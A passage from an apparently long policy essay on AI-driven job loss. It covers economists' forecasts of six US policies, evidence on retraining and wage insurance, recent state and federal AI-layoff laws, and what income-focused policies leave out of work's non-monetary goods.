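| Free time | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Skill | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Company | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Contribution | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 23 | 22 |
| Any good below 3? | Yes, skill | Yes, company and contribution | No |

Having no job gives the highest total, but it leaves her lonely and with little sense of being useful. The old job also misses a minimum, because it taught her almost nothing. Only the two-day job meets every minimum. If contribution counted double, it would also have the highest total, with 25 points against 24 for each of the others. The best mix of work, income and free time therefore depends on the weights and the minimums, and anyone who recommends a mix has to defend both.

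The scores without a job could improve if she found company and a way to contribute elsewhere, so the theory must also include other sources of each good. Volunteering and state-created jobs are two possibilities. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. Chan and colleagues report that such jobs can sustain high well-being. They can also make people dependent on the state and unwilling to accept ordinary wages.

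It is harder to say how much is enough. The British finding that even a job of up to eight hours a week improves mental health helps only partly, because it is limited to mental health. Eight hours a week might be plenty for company but far too little to become a good surgeon. Gheaus and Herzog admit that the goods they describe are difficult to measure, and suggest concentrating on jobs that fall below some minimum. This is a sensible start, because people can often agree that a job offers no chance to learn anything even if they disagree about how to rank two decent jobs.

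The answers will also differ from person to person. A retired teacher with grandchildren nearby may already have all the company she wants, while a man of 25 who has just moved to a new city may depend on a job for it, and an average would describe neither well. The same person can also do well on one measure and worse on another. Chan and colleagues find that retired people, though mostly satisfied, may lose a little of their sense of purpose.

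Finally, someone has to decide how people spend their time. Danaher would leave people free to choose their own pursuits, whereas Althorpe and Finneron-Burns would compel them to share in care. Gheaus and Herzog suggest a modest change to employment agencies, which often threaten to stop people's benefits unless they take whatever job is available. The agencies would take some account of which goods each person hopes to get from work. The clerk could probably judge better than any official whether she would prefer a two-day job or none. But she can choose only if an employer offers the two-day job and someone pays the rest of her income, and she can't arrange either by herself.

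## The policy gap

The clerk in the last section would need public help to get both a two-day job and the rest of her income, and current policy offers her neither. Governments have few measures in place that could cope with the job losses some forecasters expect. They have also said little about what such measures should achieve beyond getting people back to work. A country could pay generous benefits to people who lose their jobs and still leave them feeling useless all day.

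Morgan wrote in 2019 that aspects of the coming technological change were "everyone's concern but currently no one's ultimate responsibility". He compared this to financial stability before the 2008 crisis, when regulators supervised individual banks but hardly anyone was in charge of the system as a whole. American policy on jobs is similarly divided. States run unemployment insurance, Congress sets federal taxes, local boards run schools and the Department of Labor collects statistics. Morgan thinks the responsibility then falls on workers to prepare themselves, and that this makes preparation by the rest of society seem less urgent.

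The Federal Reserve is a partial exception, because US law has required it to pursue maximum employment since 1977. But its main tool is the interest rate. Lower rates help when jobs are scarce because customers aren't spending. They do much less for a bookkeeper replaced by software, and they make it cheaper for her employer to borrow to buy more.

### Six policies

In their survey of forecasts, Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies for the United States:

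- **Retraining:** people who lose jobs in high-risk industries get up to $25,000 a year for courses, for up to two years.
- **Unemployment insurance:** people who lose jobs in those industries get 75 per cent of their former pay for up to 18 months, and extra money if they then take a worse-paid job.
- **Basic income:** every adult citizen gets $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15 per cent value-added tax.
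- **A "Manhattan Project for AI":** the federal government spends about $120 billion a year on speeding up AI.
- **Compute tax:** the heaviest users of electricity for AI pay $50 per megawatt-hour above a threshold, and consumers receive the revenue.
- **Job guarantee:** any adult who wants one gets a federally funded job with benefits, at $15 an hour or more.

The effects in the table are the economists' median forecasts for 2030, in percentage points. The first figure reflects their overall view of the future, and the second is for a scenario of rapid AI progress.

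| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Effect on labour force participation | Effect on annual growth | Economists' chance of enactment by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.5 / +1.0 | +0.1 / +0.2 | 10% |
| Unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 64.0% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10% |
| Manhattan Project for AI | 55.8% | 44.6% | 0 / 0 | +0.3 / +0.2 | 15% |
| Basic income | 37.4% | 47.9% | –2.0 / –2.0 | 0 / 0 | 0.4% |
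| Compute tax | 30.5% | 55.2% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6.6% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 57.1% | +1.0 / +2.0 | 0 / 0 | 0.8% |

The economists' support for policies does not match their forecasts of what those policies would do. They expected a job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, but liked it least. Some called it "expensive make-work" that would draw people away from more productive employers. Most supported better unemployment insurance, although they expected it to change neither participation nor growth. Some of these supporters valued it for helping households get by.

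The public and the economists made similar economic forecasts, but the public was four times as likely to support a job guarantee. The two groups seem to disagree more about the purpose of policy than about the effects of AI.

Retraining is a reasonable response to the future that most of these economists expect, with unemployment at about 5 per cent. Its effect looks small beside the fall in labour force participation they forecast if AI progresses rapidly. Karger and colleagues report that the economists expect participation to fall from 62.6 to 59.1 per cent by 2030 in that scenario, partly because of ageing. Retraining would recover one percentage point. The economists were asked which policies they supported without being given a scenario, so their answers do not show what they would want if AI progressed rapidly. Several doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI improved.

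### Help for people between jobs

Retraining works when employers have vacancies that job seekers lack the skills to fill. The evidence on how well it works is mixed. Tawil cites research on a large American programme whose benefits faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Other research suggests that courses in technical subjects and health care can raise wages, while courses in sales, services and social science probably do not. But technical jobs are among the most exposed to AI. Tawil therefore favours short courses and training on the job, because skills then have less time to lose value before workers use them.

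Retraining can't help everyone if there are too few jobs. Suppose 100 people are looking for work and employers have 70 vacancies, 20 of which need skills that none of the 100 have. At most 50 of them can find jobs. If 20 people learn the missing skills, 70 can find jobs. Training the other 30 would change who gets the jobs, but 30 people would still be out of work.

Unemployment insurance replaces part of workers' lost pay for a limited time, so that they can look for a job without falling behind on the rent. Unemployment harms Americans' health less in states with more generous benefits, so the insurance does some good even if it creates no jobs. Many of the economists surveyed thought its effects on employment would cancel out. Benefits keep people in the labour force, because recipients must look for work, and give them time to find a job that suits them. But benefits can also lead people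 to search for longer, and employers pay for them through higher payroll taxes.

Unemployment insurance helps only for a limited time. Under the scheme in the survey, someone who earned $60,000 a year would get $67,500 over 18 months, and then nothing. American unemployment insurance also generally requires recent earnings, so it does little for graduates who cannot find a first job. There is more evidence for this group than for any other that AI has made work harder to find.

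Wage insurance pays people who find a new job at lower pay. In the survey's version, it covers half the difference for up to two years, so someone who goes from $50,000 a year to $40,000 receives an extra $5,000 a year. This makes it easier to accept the new job instead of holding out for one that matches the old pay.

Wage insurance has the strongest evidence of the three. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied the version in Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lost jobs because of foreign competition. The insurance covered workers aged 50 and over, so the researchers could compare people just above and just below that age. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, it shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters, or nearly four months, and raised workers' total earnings over the following years by more than $18,000. It also paid for itself, once the researchers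 counted its effects on other taxes and benefits. Even so, Congress let the programme lapse, and it stopped taking new applications in 2022.

These workers lost their jobs when other jobs were available. Wage insurance pays nothing to someone who finds no job, and it only postpones the loss if pay falls permanently. A worker who drops from $50,000 to $20,000 would receive $15,000 a year for two years and then have to live on $20,000.

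### What governments have enacted

By December 2026, several American states had new rules about AI and layoffs, but the rules only provide information and don't help workers. Larger US employers already have to give notice of mass layoffs, and a law California passed in September requires them to say in these notices whether AI is responsible (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The state must also publish a quarterly summary. Giella says the law takes effect in July 2027, whereas KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) says 1 January. A similar rule took effect in Connecticut in October.

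New York has had such a rule since 2025, but in its first year no employer cited AI in a layoff notice. From January to November 2026, companies across the country attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI, according to a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas that Giella cites. New York has about 6 per cent of American jobs, so its share would be roughly 8,500. Some of those cuts would have been too small to need a notice, but it is hard to believe that all of them were. Either companies exaggerate AI's role to investors or they leave it out of official forms. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

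Even notices filled out honestly would not show that a company had stopped hiring graduates. New York's legislature has passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, which would make private employers report how AI is affecting their workforce. Its supporters were still asking the governor to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

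The federal government has mostly used powers and money it already had. In July 2025 the Department of Labor took on the task of creating an AI Workforce Research Hub to study AI's effects on American workers and plan for different scenarios. The hub is meant to combine government statistics with private companies' data, according to the Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub*. That could be very useful, because data from payroll and hiring companies can show changes before official surveys do. But in June 2026 the department was still preparing to launch the hub "in the coming months", according to CDO Magazine's *Labor Department to Launch AI Workforce Hub With New Economic Data Insights* (2026), and the official in charge could not give FedScoop a date.

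The Department of Labor (2025) has also encouraged states to spend existing training funds on AI skills. In April 2026 the department opened a website to help employers add those skills to apprenticeships.

Other governments also rely mainly on programmes that they did not design for mass job loss:

- **Britain:** the Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled the maximum penalty for employers that fail to consult staff before large redundancies, from 90 to 180 days' pay per worker. This applies whatever the cause of the redundancies. The government also aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030, but that is a target and not a law.
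- **The European Union:** a 2021 regulation lets a fund for displaced workers pay for training and job-search help after large layoffs, including those that automation causes. Normally at least 200 people must have lost their jobs. The AI Act of 2024 will require employers to tell workers before they use high-risk AI systems at work, but it gives workers no right to keep their jobs.
- **Singapore:** since April 2025, people on low and middle incomes who lose their jobs can receive up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work. Workers aged 40 and over can get an allowance of up to S$3,000 a month for as long as two years while they study full-time.

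Singapore's offer is the most generous of these to someone who needs a new occupation, but it still assumes there will be a job at the end of the course.

### What is still only proposed

The larger American measures are bills in Congress. Many of the recent ones would set up training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

Better information is the policy goal with the clearest support in both parties. In 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. House members introduced a version in June 2026. In July, another bipartisan pair of senators called for more data on AI and work (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026).

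Democrats have proposed more expensive measures. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax large technology companies to pay for training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net. Its supporters include trade union leaders (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of worker. Benefits could last 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, compared with the usual maximum today of 26 weeks (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026).

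### Which policy fits which forecast

People who expect different things from AI should want different policies, and they largely do. The table shows how the main positions in the debate view each policy measure. Few writers have given a view on every measure, so some entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Measure | Second machine age | Paid work runs short | Work changes but does not run out | Technology is chosen | Less work is welcome |
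|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better data on AI and jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining | Yes | At first | Yes | Yes | Low priority |
| Wage and unemployment insurance | Yes | At first | Yes | Yes | Too little |
| More equal taxes on labour and machines | Yes | Yes, to raise money | Optional | Yes | No, if it slows automation |
| Shared ownership of capital | Perhaps | Yes | Not needed | Perhaps | Yes |
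| Basic income | Perhaps later | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Shorter working week | No | Perhaps | Optional | Perhaps | Yes |

Better data makes sense under every position, and insurance for displaced workers makes sense under most. Even someone who thinks paid work will eventually run out should want wage insurance while it is still shrinking. Tawil similarly recommends better data, plus trials of wage insurance and training for workers in occupations, such as customer service, that are likely to lose jobs whichever of his three camps is right.

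Taxing capital and labour more equally appeals to different people for different reasons. Acemoglu and Johnson want to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. People who expect wages to shrink as a share of income are mainly concerned that a government which relies on taxing wages will run short of money just as more people need its help.

The positions differ most on basic income. Korinek and Juelfs would move gradually from benefits that depend on work to income that does not. If work is only changing, a basic income is an expensive way to help the minority who lose their jobs.

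The measures that suit most positions in the debate are also the smallest. They are a sensible place to start, but agreeing on them does not settle what a government should do if unemployment reaches 12 per cent.

### The case for waiting

Those who expect slow change want little for now beyond better data and targeted changes to existing programmes. In Tawil's summary, they regard dramatic steps, such as trying to limit the spread of AI, as "premature and likely counterproductive". Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) likewise argues for targeted policies that can adapt, because AI will affect some workers much more than others.

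They have good reason. In 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wanted a guaranteed income to meet an emergency that never came, though the policy might still have been a good idea.

Acting early can also do harm. A government that paid thousands of people to learn programming in 2021 would have trained them for one of the jobs in which AI then improved fastest. Taxes can also do harm by making workers more expensive compared with machines. The unemployment insurance in the survey would raise employers' payroll tax by nine percentage points on the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, a small increase of at most $630 a year per worker.

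Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) takes the opposite view, that uncertainty is "no excuse for failing to enact policies" that would help workers today. A task force run by Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wants governments, companies and others to design or carry out its 19 recommendations, ideally within 12 to 24 months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026).

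How much to do now depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose it costs $1 billion to design and test a wage insurance scheme, and having it ready would save $20 billion if mass job losses came. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of those losses is above 5 per cent. A full programme that cost $100 billion and would save $200 billion would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 50 per cent. So someone who thinks Amodei is probably wrong can consistently support trials and oppose a basic income.

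A government can also pass a law now that takes effect only if things get bad, as Wyden's longer benefits would. Such a law costs little if the forecasts are wrong, which answers much of the case for waiting. But it needs the right trigger. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, so about 7.7 million more people would have to be looking for work before it reached the 8.5 per cent that triggers 52 weeks of benefits. In the economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress, unemployment is only 6 per cent in both 2030 and 2050, because so many people leave the labour force instead, so the 52 weeks of benefits would never start. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a better trigger.

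Waiting to decide who owns the machines is riskier than waiting to retrain workers. A government can start a training course late, though some people will suffer in the meantime. But if Brynjolfsson is right about the Turing Trap, workers can demand a share of the gains only while employers still need them. A fund that gives every citizen a stake in capital would then be much harder to win after the job losses than before.

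### What the measures leave out

Most of these policies treat losing a job as losing pay, or as a problem that another job will solve. The table shows how far each policy would replace the main things a job provides if the person does not find another ordinary job. "Contribution" includes the recognition that comes with contributing.

| Measure | Income | Skill | Company | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
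| AI layoff notices | No | No | No | No |
| Unemployment insurance | Part, for some months | No | No | No |
| Wage insurance | No | No | No | No |
| Retraining | Sometimes an allowance | Yes, though perhaps with no use for it | During the course | No |
| Basic income | Yes, if it is high enough | Only free time to learn | Only free time to meet people | Only free time to help others |
| Job guarantee | Yes | Depends on the job | Usually | If the work is useful |

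Wage insurance has the best evidence behind it, but it gives nothing to a displaced worker who doesn't find a new job. If she does find one, the insurance makes up only for lost pay, and the job may lack other things her old one offered. A bookkeeper who becomes a night security guard might recover half her lost pay, but she would still have lost the colleagues she worked with.

A job guarantee comes closest to replacing everything a job provides, which may be one reason the public likes it. The Marienthal scheme suggests that it can work if the jobs suit the people who take them. The version in the survey includes some safeguards: local projects must benefit the community and may not duplicate existing public jobs. But it would be far larger than the Marienthal scheme, and the economists' worry about make-work matters for well-being as well as output. People who know that nobody needs their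 work gain company and a routine, but little sense of contributing.

Retraining programmes could aim to do more. US law measures their success mainly by whether participants have jobs afterwards, what they earn and which qualifications they gain. By these measures, a course succeeds if it moves a lonely man into a better-paid but lonelier job, and fails if it leaves him without a job but with friends and a useful role as a volunteer. If paid work really were running short, the second result would be better.

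The survey of economists has the same gap. Karger and colleagues asked about life satisfaction, which the economists expected to average 6.5 out of 10 in 2050 with rapid AI progress and 6.7 with slow progress. But they asked how each of the six policies would change only economic growth and participation, so the economists didn't forecast which policy would most improve people's lives.

Without a stated goal, readers cannot tell whether some of the forecast effects are good or bad. The economists expected a basic income to lower participation by two percentage points, or more than five million people. That drop is a serious drawback if the goal is to keep people in work, but it may be the main benefit if the goal is to let people leave jobs they dislike. One economist in the survey saw the drop as part of a shift towards "a leisure society where work becomes optional for many". Whether that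 shift would be welcome depends on who leaves work and what they do next, which the participation rate does not measure.

Governments could begin to study how wage insurance and training affect people's lives without first settling what a good life is. The trials of these policies that Tawil recommends will have to track people's jobs and pay anyway. Researchers could also ask participants about company, skill, recognition and a sense of purpose, as Kasy and Lehner did in Marienthal, and compare the answers with those of people who did not take part.
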